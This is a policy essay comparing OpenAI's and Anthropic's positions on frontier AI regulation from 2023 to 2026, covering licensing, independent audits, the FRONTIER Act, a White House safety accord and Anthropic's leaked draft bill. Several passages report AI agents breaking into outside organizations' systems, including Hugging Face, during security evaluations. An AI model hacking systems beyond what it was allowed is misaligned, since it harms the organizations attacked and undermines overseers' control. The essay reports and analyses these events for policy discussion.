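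Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, gives a less flattering account of OpenAI's consistency, arguing that the constant is "who holds the pen." On this reading, the company will accept state or federal rules, even mandatory ones, if it can help write them. Politico found that the California and New York laws largely reflected OpenAI's preferences, and Lehane described his success in working through the two governors' offices. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered the governor's decisions. Stan's reading explains the choice of state laws better than it does the audits in Illinois, which surprised even a critic who had followed OpenAI's lobbying closely.

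### The September call for mandatory rules

By September, OpenAI had stopped treating voluntary commitments as sufficient. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" on September 9 and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He wanted the rules to cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. The request had these parts:

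- common requirements for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity protections
- clear rules for reporting incidents, including prompt written notice to an organization whose systems a developer's model has broken into
- a duty to monitor models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that violates human intent or set limits, and to show that the safeguards work
- better national preparedness
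- shared ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement

Several of these go further than the June blueprint, in which OpenAI wanted companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models. In September it extended the proposed duty to break-ins during development and evaluation, where its own agents had caused trouble that year. Lehane also wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop." A government that could enforce such a bar would have more power than one that only licensed releases, because it could stop work on a model before the developer had finished it. But he didn't say who would decide that a company had reached the bar, or what would happen to a company that kept developing its model anyway.

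The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Lehane's post mentions such a gate, but as one of OpenAI's own safeguards. The company evaluated the alignment of its Astra model before allowing broader internal use. He names no outside judge, so presumably OpenAI chose the test, ran it and decided whether Astra had passed. Under the company's federal plan, CAISI would run a separate test before public release, but the developer would still make the final decision.

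On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for designating organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. The other two concern children's use of companion chatbots and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Endorsing SB 813 seems at odds with the July warning about technical reviews by states. Lehane said OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, but that California could show how to do them while Congress failed to act.

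He also admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities." This is more candid than claiming that the company always held the same position, and because he named the condition, the conditional view is easier to test.

### The endorsement of the FRONTIER Act's assessors

Six days later, Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI backed the federal FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. He had met one of the bill's sponsors the day before and made clear that the company could support IVOs, according to 金融界's *OpenAI支持美众议院两党AI安全提案关键条款* (2026), an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial news site.

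OpenAI had already proposed a federal mandate for third-party assessment in June, although CBS News described its support for the FRONTIER Act's mandate as the first time it had backed one. It may have been the first time the company did so for a particular bill. The June blueprint would have required CAISI-certified organizations to assess developers periodically, including their internal use of highly capable models. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would do something quite similar, so Lehane was accepting another version of OpenAI's proposal.

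According to CBS News, OpenAI supported only "parts" of the bill, and the IVO requirement is the only part Lehane is known to have endorsed. Of the other provisions, some resemble things OpenAI had asked for, such as published safety frameworks, annual audits, incident reports and preemption. OpenAI had said little about others, including the registration of large developers and the size of the fines. One provision, the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model in an emergency, conflicts with the spirit of the blueprint.

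OpenAI is not known to have publicly opposed that emergency power. Denying CAISI a routine veto over releases is compatible with letting a cabinet secretary act in an emergency. But the omission matters because the IVOs depend on that power. If Congress kept the IVOs and removed the emergency orders, an assessor could still warn of a danger, but the Secretary could not suspend the model in response.

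The bill is also weaker than the blueprint in that it lacks the mandatory government evaluation before release that OpenAI had requested in June. If the company were simply agreeing to whatever Congress seemed likely to impose, it would have had no reason to propose this evaluation.

OpenAI does not seem to have extended its endorsement to the rest of the bill since then. In a memo about the 2028 presidential election that became public on November 2, Lehane called for a "third path" between people who would let AI advance "without speed limits" and people who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite." Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported that the company was preparing to push for such limits. "Speed limits" might mean a cap on the rate of progress, like the one Altman, Brockman and Sutskever floated in May 2023, or it might mean very little.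 Lehane supported his position with polling in which 53 percent of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards and 24 percent wanted a pause.

### How the 2026 proposals compare with Altman's plan

| | Altman in 2023 | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those above a capability threshold, with most pressure on the leading companies | The handful of laboratories building the most capable systems |
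| License | Yes, and the agency could revoke it | No |
| Government body | A new agency | A stronger, permanent CAISI |
| Tests before release | The model must pass them | The model must undergo them, but the developer decides |
| Independent experts | Check whether the model meets the safety standards | Audit the company every year and assess its technical safeguards periodically |
| International rules | An authority like the IAEA | A US-led forum and compatible national standards |
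| State laws | Not part of his answer to Kennedy | Overridden once a federal framework is in place |

The scope of the regulation OpenAI supports has hardly changed. In 2023, Altman wanted rules only for frontier models, worried about burdening small companies and open-source developers, and thought the rules would need to apply internationally. Lehane repeated all of this in 2026. OpenAI did not start out wanting to regulate the whole AI industry and later narrow its demand.

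OpenAI's plan also includes testing and independent scrutiny, as Altman's 2023 proposal did. It is more developed in some ways, because it names a tester and asks for a deadline. It also covers whistleblowers and the internal use of models.

The government's power over a release has nearly disappeared, because the developer now keeps the decision throughout. The auditors' task has also changed. Altman wanted them to check a model's scores against a standard, while an annual auditor under the blueprint would mostly check whether the company had kept its promises.

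The company's retreat looks larger or smaller depending on which of Altman's statements one compares its position with. His written testimony was firm only about safety requirements, and the blueprint includes the external tests and published results he asked for there. The retreat looks larger when the comparison is with his spoken answer to Kennedy and his written reply of June 22, 2023, which both endorsed licensing outright.

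OpenAI defends its new design in the blueprint by arguing that a new institution needs time to build expertise and credibility, that slow reviews would discourage developers from releasing models in small steps, and that evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper." These are sensible concerns, and in 2023 Altman also raised the danger of slowing American industry. But he was then proposing an agency with the power to refuse a release, so OpenAI can't present the absence of that power as one of his original conditions. Not all frontier developers share OpenAI's objection, either. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block dangerous models.

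### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that OpenAI named no federal bill in its September post. Lehane wrote only that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress and that the company expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar. The Senate negotiators had not published their text, so he could hardly have endorsed it, but the FRONTIER Act had been public for seven weeks and S. 2938 for almost a year. In the same post he named by number four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them that day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

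OpenAI's defenders can reply that a company gains little by picking one bill while several groups of lawmakers are still negotiating, and that Lehane did name a bill less than a week later. But OpenAI seemed to prefer the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, which Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on September 14 that OpenAI was the most supportive of those talks. The text was secret, so it is hard to know whether the critics were right, but if they were, OpenAI's call for mandatory rules was compatible with quite weak ones.

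A partial endorsement also carried little risk for OpenAI, which could take credit for supporting the FRONTIER Act without accepting its emergency orders or fines, and the bill was not close to becoming law. The Next Web adds that OpenAI's September requests cover what a large developer already does, so a smaller rival would bear most of the new cost.

This objection is weaker for the IVOs than for the rest. OpenAI is almost certainly large enough to need one, and US federal law doesn't currently require any developer to accept such close scrutiny. Start-ups would be exempt, so the rule would do little to keep small competitors out. Still, agreeing at a roundtable has no consequences for OpenAI until Congress acts. Its support for the Illinois audits is better evidence that it will accept outside scrutiny, because that bill was about to pass.

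OpenAI's history is harder to explain on this view, because eighteen months before it asked for mandatory rules, it had asked the White House for voluntary ones. In an interview at the time, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane defended the offer by saying that companies should get relief from state rules as an incentive to take part, because those rules were "not going to be anywhere near as good" as federal ones. If OpenAI had wanted binding federal rules all along, it is odd that its March 2025 document about what the federal government should do left them out.

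The most plausible reply relies on the condition that Lehane himself named. Altman told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for the approach to AGI, not for the models of the day. On that view, OpenAI could favor voluntary testing while its models were less dangerous and mandatory testing once they became more capable, without changing its principles. The models improved greatly between March 2025 and September 2026, and the company's agents broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's position also became stricter over the summer of 2026, as a supporter of this view would expect.

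But by the same reasoning, the case for a license should have become stronger too. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled researchers several days, and he repeated a call by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "extreme caution." If Altman meant what he told Hirono, OpenAI's models are now much closer to the point at which he wanted the government to license them. As they approached that point, OpenAI again supported tests and auditors, but not a license or the power to refuse a release.

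## The view that commercial interest and politics set the positions

OpenAI's preference for audits over licenses could also have a commercial or political explanation. The commercial explanation is that companies back rules they can already meet, especially if those rules burden their rivals, and resist rules that could keep their own products off the market. The political explanation is that companies ask for whatever officials or voters are receptive to. Under either explanation, a proposal's level of detail matters little.

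### A license as a barrier to entry

Open-source developers suspected Altman's motives as soon as he proposed a license. In May 2023 Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said requiring a license to train models would be like requiring one to write code. He thought licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving away its own models, so LeCun was also defending his employer's strategy.

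The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI start-ups, made this charge at more length in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they believed alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers gained because the bans removed their legal competition. Andreessen cast people who fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. On this theory, Altman could sincerely fear his own technology and still gain from a law that kept others from building it.

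The economic theory goes back to George Stigler's 1971 article. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over who may enter the market is one of the most valuable things a government can give them. A rule that shuts out competitors may cost each customer only a few dollars, so hardly any customers fight it, while the few companies that gain millions have a strong reason to lobby. An industry can also capture an agency later, when the agency depends on it for expertise and staff. This risk is unusually high in AI, because in 2023 even OpenAI could not give Kennedy a list of tests with pass marks, and an agency would have had to learn from the companies it was supposed to judge.

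Altman replied that his license would apply only above a threshold. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would never need one. This answers the charge for most small firms, but not for those OpenAI has most reason to fear. A start-up about to train a model as good as OpenAI's would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI could probably afford to wait six months for a license, while a start-up that had borrowed to pay for the training might run out of money.

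### Would OpenAI's 2026 rules keep anyone out?

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for national rules would exempt start-ups and open-weight models. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, an apparently AI-written analysis, calls this exemption a "regulatory moat" because only rich companies could afford to comply, but exempt start-ups would pay nothing to comply. If anything, the exemption helps OpenAI's smaller competitors, which could release models without the audits OpenAI would have to pay for.

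S. 2938 does not exempt small developers, so it would protect OpenAI from competitors better than a bill that exempts them. OpenAI did not endorse it, which suggests that limiting competition was not the company's main aim.

A weaker form of the charge holds, because the FRONTIER Act would give large companies real advantages, though far smaller ones than a license that newcomers could not get. If an assessment by an independent verification organization cost $50 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a company just above the act's $5 billion revenue threshold, but 0.1 percent from one with $50 billion. Hospitals and banks might also insist on buying audited models, which an exempt start-up could not offer unless it paid for an audit voluntarily.

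The evidence fits the other half of the commercial explanation better. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI accepted many duties but left the release decision with the developer, as one would expect of a company protecting its freedom to sell.

It is harder to explain why Altman asked for a revocable license in 2023, since OpenAI wanted to sell its models then too. Perhaps a license later became less valuable to OpenAI because it would protect the company from fewer competitors while restricting it as much as before. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and an American license would not stop developers around the world from downloading such a model. That would give OpenAI a commercial reason to change its mind between the two Senate hearings, though this is a guess about motive.

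### A new administration

Federal AI politics also changed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. He added that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, the government should consider whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. A company that asked for licensing in 2025 would therefore have been asking an administration that was already suspicious of such requests. The title of the AI strategy the administration published that July, *Winning the Race* (2025), made its priorities clear.

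OpenAI's Lehane was fairly open about adapting to the new administration. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, an interview from the week of the company's March 2025 submission, he said OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going." He had been at the White House the week before. He described a "vibe shift" in which the biggest risk might be missing out on AI's benefits.

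Lobbyists match a company's requests to a new government's priorities, so these remarks do not prove that OpenAI had changed its view of the danger. But Lehane also gave a reason unrelated to Trump, saying that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying the technology. If he meant it, the company had lowered its estimate of the risk about a year before its agents began breaking into other organizations' computers.

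Microsoft's Smith moved in the same direction as Altman and rejected pre-approval at the same May 2025 hearing. Politics explains this better than OpenAI's own history does, because a change of government affects both companies at once, while they are unlikely to have learned the same lesson independently at the same time. Their shared commercial interests could also explain the shift.

Competition with China explains the companies' positions less well than it seems to, because they have drawn such different conclusions from it. In 2023 Altman treated China as a reason to design an American license carefully. In March 2025 OpenAI treated it as a reason to free American developers from state laws. In September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI argued that the United States had to set credible standards at home before it could lead internationally. Chinese models improved over those years, which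 might justify some change in position, but would not explain a change in one direction and then the other.

In a September 2026 post quoted by Solender, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that President Xi had announced China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy."

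### Political money

By then, investors and executives were spending money to influence politics directly. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. It asks Congress to replace differing state AI laws with one national framework, and supports candidates who agree. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law as a state legislator.

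The Brockmans also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). AI executives and investors were among the committee's largest individual donors that year.

AI political spending does not all support the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, cites reporting that AI money in the 2028 campaign will far exceed what the industry spent on the midterms.

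This record fits poorly with the 2023 charge of regulatory capture, when Andreessen accused AI chief executives of wanting a cartel. Two years later, his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same committee, which was attacking the sponsor of a state law that applied mainly to the largest developers. If incumbents had wanted regulation as a barrier to entry, their money should have gone to candidates who supported it.

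The donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI itself, because Brockman gave his own money and a "national framework" could mean either the voluntary program OpenAI wanted in 2025 or the mandatory rules it wanted in 2026. Still, a senator who heard Lehane ask for binding rules might reasonably wonder how hard OpenAI would work to pass them while its president was helping to defeat people who wrote such rules.

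### A voluntary review that was hard to refuse

In June 2026 the White House itself moved toward testing frontier models. President Trump's executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

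OpenAI published its blueprint the day after the order, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted. Like the order, the blueprint had the government test models without the power to stop them, although OpenAI wanted the tests to be mandatory. The company thus proposed mandatory federal testing only after a deregulating president had accepted voluntary testing, as the political explanation would predict. But OpenAI can hardly have written the blueprint overnight, so it may have had the idea before the order was issued.

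The arrangement soon became less voluntary in practice. By July, a month after imposing export controls on Fable 5, the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases. At the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary.

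Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had supported Trump's deregulation considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation," according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Changes in the alternative to federal legislation give companies a reason to support it, even if they like regulation no better than before. In early 2025 the alternative was state laws and very little federal control. By July 2026 it was unwritten federal rules that officials could change at will. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would alarm a company that otherwise faced no rule, but they look fairly attractive compared with the treatment of Fable 5 because the bill at least sets out a procedure.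 The political explanation can therefore account for a company becoming friendlier to a law as its text becomes more detailed, which is the opposite of what the specificity view predicts.

The unwritten rules also strengthened the charge of regulatory capture. On August 4 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle how the reviews would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen advocates from the left and right called for the administration to release details of the framework, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

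The document was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. A small company can't take reassurance from a threshold if it doesn't know where that threshold is set. If such a license favors the companies that took part in the discussions, it does so without any of them having asked Congress for it.

### Break-ins, resignations and share offerings

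In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models hacking outside systems, and Meta had reported an incident too. The incidents mattered for policy because real companies had become victims and members of Congress could name them. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and planned a subcommittee investigation. House Democrats began preparing a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won the chamber in November.

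Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI added to the pressure in early September by speaking publicly about the risk of extinction. According to LaCasse, people close to the Senate negotiations said that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main reason for the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good.

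OpenAI called for mandatory rules while these incidents were drawing publicity. Its defenders can say that the incidents were evidence of danger and the company responded to it, while a critic would say that it responded to the publicity.

The two readings differ about timing, because OpenAI knew of some safety concerns before the public did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman supported legislation to slow AI development only after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's largest move came closer to the embarrassment of the attack than to the internal warnings.

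That favors the political reading only slightly, because executives hear many warnings that come to nothing, and a break-in is better evidence than a memo predicting one. The blueprint also proposed mandatory tests and audits before the July attack, so publicity about the attack cannot explain the whole change.

Planned share offerings gave OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to care about regulation. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors can estimate the cost of a yearly audit more easily than the chance that officials will suddenly withdraw a company's best model. They would also dislike a law giving officials the power to do this. A company preparing to sell shares should therefore want a predictable federal law with no veto over releases,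 which is close to what OpenAI requested.

The offering is unlikely to be the main cause, though. On September 29 Altman said OpenAI would delay it until the company could "make confident safety decisions," and OpenAI still seemed interested in rules after that. According to Hashim and colleagues, Altman and Brockman published a call in early December for standards to keep people in control of the future. But standards need not be laws, and OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would worry about many of the same risks.

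### The White House accord

On the day Altman announced the delay, Brockman signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on OpenAI's behalf. Trump signed it too, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had endorsed a federal license in 2023, did not sign.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits each company to four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

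1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

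The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it created no legal duties. Its text states that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. The promise may mean little for Jensen Huang's Nvidia, because it mainly sells chips.

The auditor resembles the independent assessor that OpenAI had endorsed in the FRONTIER Act two weeks earlier, but it has far less power because it reports to the company's own board instead of the government. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor also checks whether controls are "operating as intended," so a company whose controls were designed to do little could pass easily.

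The September document set no dates. In early December the companies agreed with a White House task force to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31 and to aim for a first board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

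### Did the accord take the pressure off Congress?

The companies and the White House had an obvious reason to hope that their safety accord would be enough. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start." In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

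The Senate talks had already stalled before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused the stall. Everett and Gold wrote on September 16, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. On the morning of the signing, Cruz told them that the negotiators had no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and January.

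The accord could still have made it easier for senators to let the matter drop. If it did, it did not affect everyone. Democrats won the midterm elections, and by December 4 Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, all with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a government power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. That makes it a true licensing bill, and closer to Altman's 2023 plan than S. 2938 or the original FRONTIER Act.
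- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, as most developers had wanted a federal bill to do. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the new version, and the Senate negotiators' bill was not on the list. Pressure for a law therefore seems to have grown among Democrats and perhaps weakened among Republicans. The election could explain both changes just as well as the accord could, because Democrats who expect to control Congress in January have less reason to compromise.

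The accord's effect on the companies' own lobbying is harder to judge. A company can cite it as a first step, as Amodei did, or as a reason a law is no longer urgent. Companies would be more tempted to make the second argument if Congress seriously considered a bill as strict as Schiff's.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should change a company's position | What would count against it |
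|---|---|---|
| Support fades when rules become specific | The publication of detailed text, even if the rule is mild | Support for a detailed bill, or a retreat before any text exists |
| Support was always conditional | A condition the company named in advance, such as more capable models | The condition comes true and the support does not follow |
| Commercial advantage | A change in who bears the cost, or in which rivals a rule would restrain | Support for a rule that could stop the company's own releases and gives it no advantage |
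| Political climate | An election, a scandal or a change in what officials want | A position that costs the company favor with everyone who has power over it |

The narrow version of the political explanation is that companies say what the White House wants to hear. OpenAI's September call for mandatory rules is evidence against this, because Trump opposed new regulation. The broad version is that companies also respond to Congress, governors and voters. This easily explains OpenAI's call, but it risks explaining any position a company takes, since some powerful audience will nearly always agree with it. The broad version is most useful for predicting when positions will change, and it predicts that rival companies will change theirs together.

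Commercial interest predicts which rules a company will accept better than politics does. It also allows for disagreement between rivals, because a rule that costs a chipmaker sales may cost a model developer very little. The two explanations predict different responses to the MONITOR Act if licensing became popular with voters and the party in control of Congress. A company that follows politics would then endorse Schiff's bill, or at least its approval rule. A company that follows its commercial interest would keep offering audits, unless it thought the license would keep out enough competitors to justify the risk to its own releases.

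## Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had written and was circulating to congressional offices. A company that opposes someone else's bill can blame the drafting, but Anthropic wrote this one itself, so it is the most direct evidence of what a frontier developer asks for when it has to choose specific terms. Anthropic had also published a detailed proposal in June, which readers can compare with the draft to see how much of it reached the legal text.

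### What Anthropic wanted in June

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published on June 10, covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to test their models for all four, publish a summary of the results, and certify every year that they had followed their own safety policies. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

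Anthropic knew that the evaluators were a weak point. Besides proposing ratings and some random assignment, it suggested that the government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. A common fund could pay them, so that none would depend on a single developer for money. Anthropic wrote that, ideally, a government agency would become able to do the evaluations itself.

On the power to stop a model, the company offered a menu. An agency could act in any of these cases:

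- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for these remedies. In an emergency, the agency might get a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, calls for a blocking power "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress."

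The framework offered such a wide range of options that a later bill could include a fairly weak blocking power and still be consistent with it. Its conditions on preemption were firmer. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. That regime should replace state law only on specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor.

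### What the draft would do

The leaked draft is 37 pages long, and its header dates the last edit to September 29. It was unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the findings section is empty, the penalty amounts are bracketed or blank, and the text includes three possible titles. The draft does not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of offices.

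The draft would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, and it also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is ten times higher, and only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue would need an IVO. Anthropic's draft would probably put more companies under regular outside evaluation. Anthropic is large enough to be covered by both the draft and the FRONTIER Act.

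Each of the largest developers would hire an outside evaluator to assess its models every 180 days. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

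The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to include more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

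The draft would bar states from setting their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation for frontier developers, but would let them keep their laws on subjects such as child safety, civil rights and privacy. It would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the FRONTIER Act would. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that Anthropic's version also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

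| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, possibly a license | Registration and self-certification |
| Protection against lenient evaluators | Ratings, random assignment, pooled funding | The fee cannot depend on the result |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the harm threshold |
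| Who orders it | An agency or a court | A court, at Commerce's request |
| State laws | Override only with a regime as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override on disclosure, incident reports, evaluation and suspending models |

The draft's narrower grounds for stopping a model may matter most. Under the framework, an agency could try to keep a developer from releasing new models just because it had never completed its evaluation. Under the draft, the same developer might pay a penalty, but a court could stop its model only with evidence of an imminent disaster.

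The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's condition for preemption, because it would override state law while leaving out several of the framework's strongest measures.

### From a dangerous finding to a blocking order

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has already released a model. Its evaluator discovers that a novice can get around the safeguards in an afternoon and obtain workable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Under the draft, this is what would have to happen before the model came off the market:

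1. The evaluator concludes that the risk is imminent and tells Commerce within 72 hours. It might not reach that conclusion, because it knows of no actual plot and could honestly call the danger serious but not imminent. It also knows that the developer chose it and could choose someone else next time.
2. Commerce decides to act. It must prepare a detailed case of its own, separate from whatever the evaluator said, although it may have no other source of information inside the company. It could also decline because it lacks experts or because the White House dislikes the idea.
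3. Commerce petitions the court. Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but a judge might still need time to examine the evidence.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator. An attack likely to kill 30 people would not be enough, however probable it was. The judge must also consider how much an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public.
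5. If the judge agrees with Commerce, the court suspends the model for 45 days.

The developer can keep selling the model until the court issues its order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would have to make the same judgment about imminence and report within the same 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model for up to 45 days without court approval, though the developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger was too urgent. The two texts have nearly identical harm thresholds, so they differ mainly in whether the model stays available during a legal dispute.

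### The criticisms and Anthropic's replies

Most of the complaints came from people who usually want stricter AI laws and had often sided with Anthropic. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as long seen as the safety-promoting lab but now on the defensive. Cimino answered the critics over the weekend after the leak, and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced much of Cimino's statement with a rebuttal to each point.

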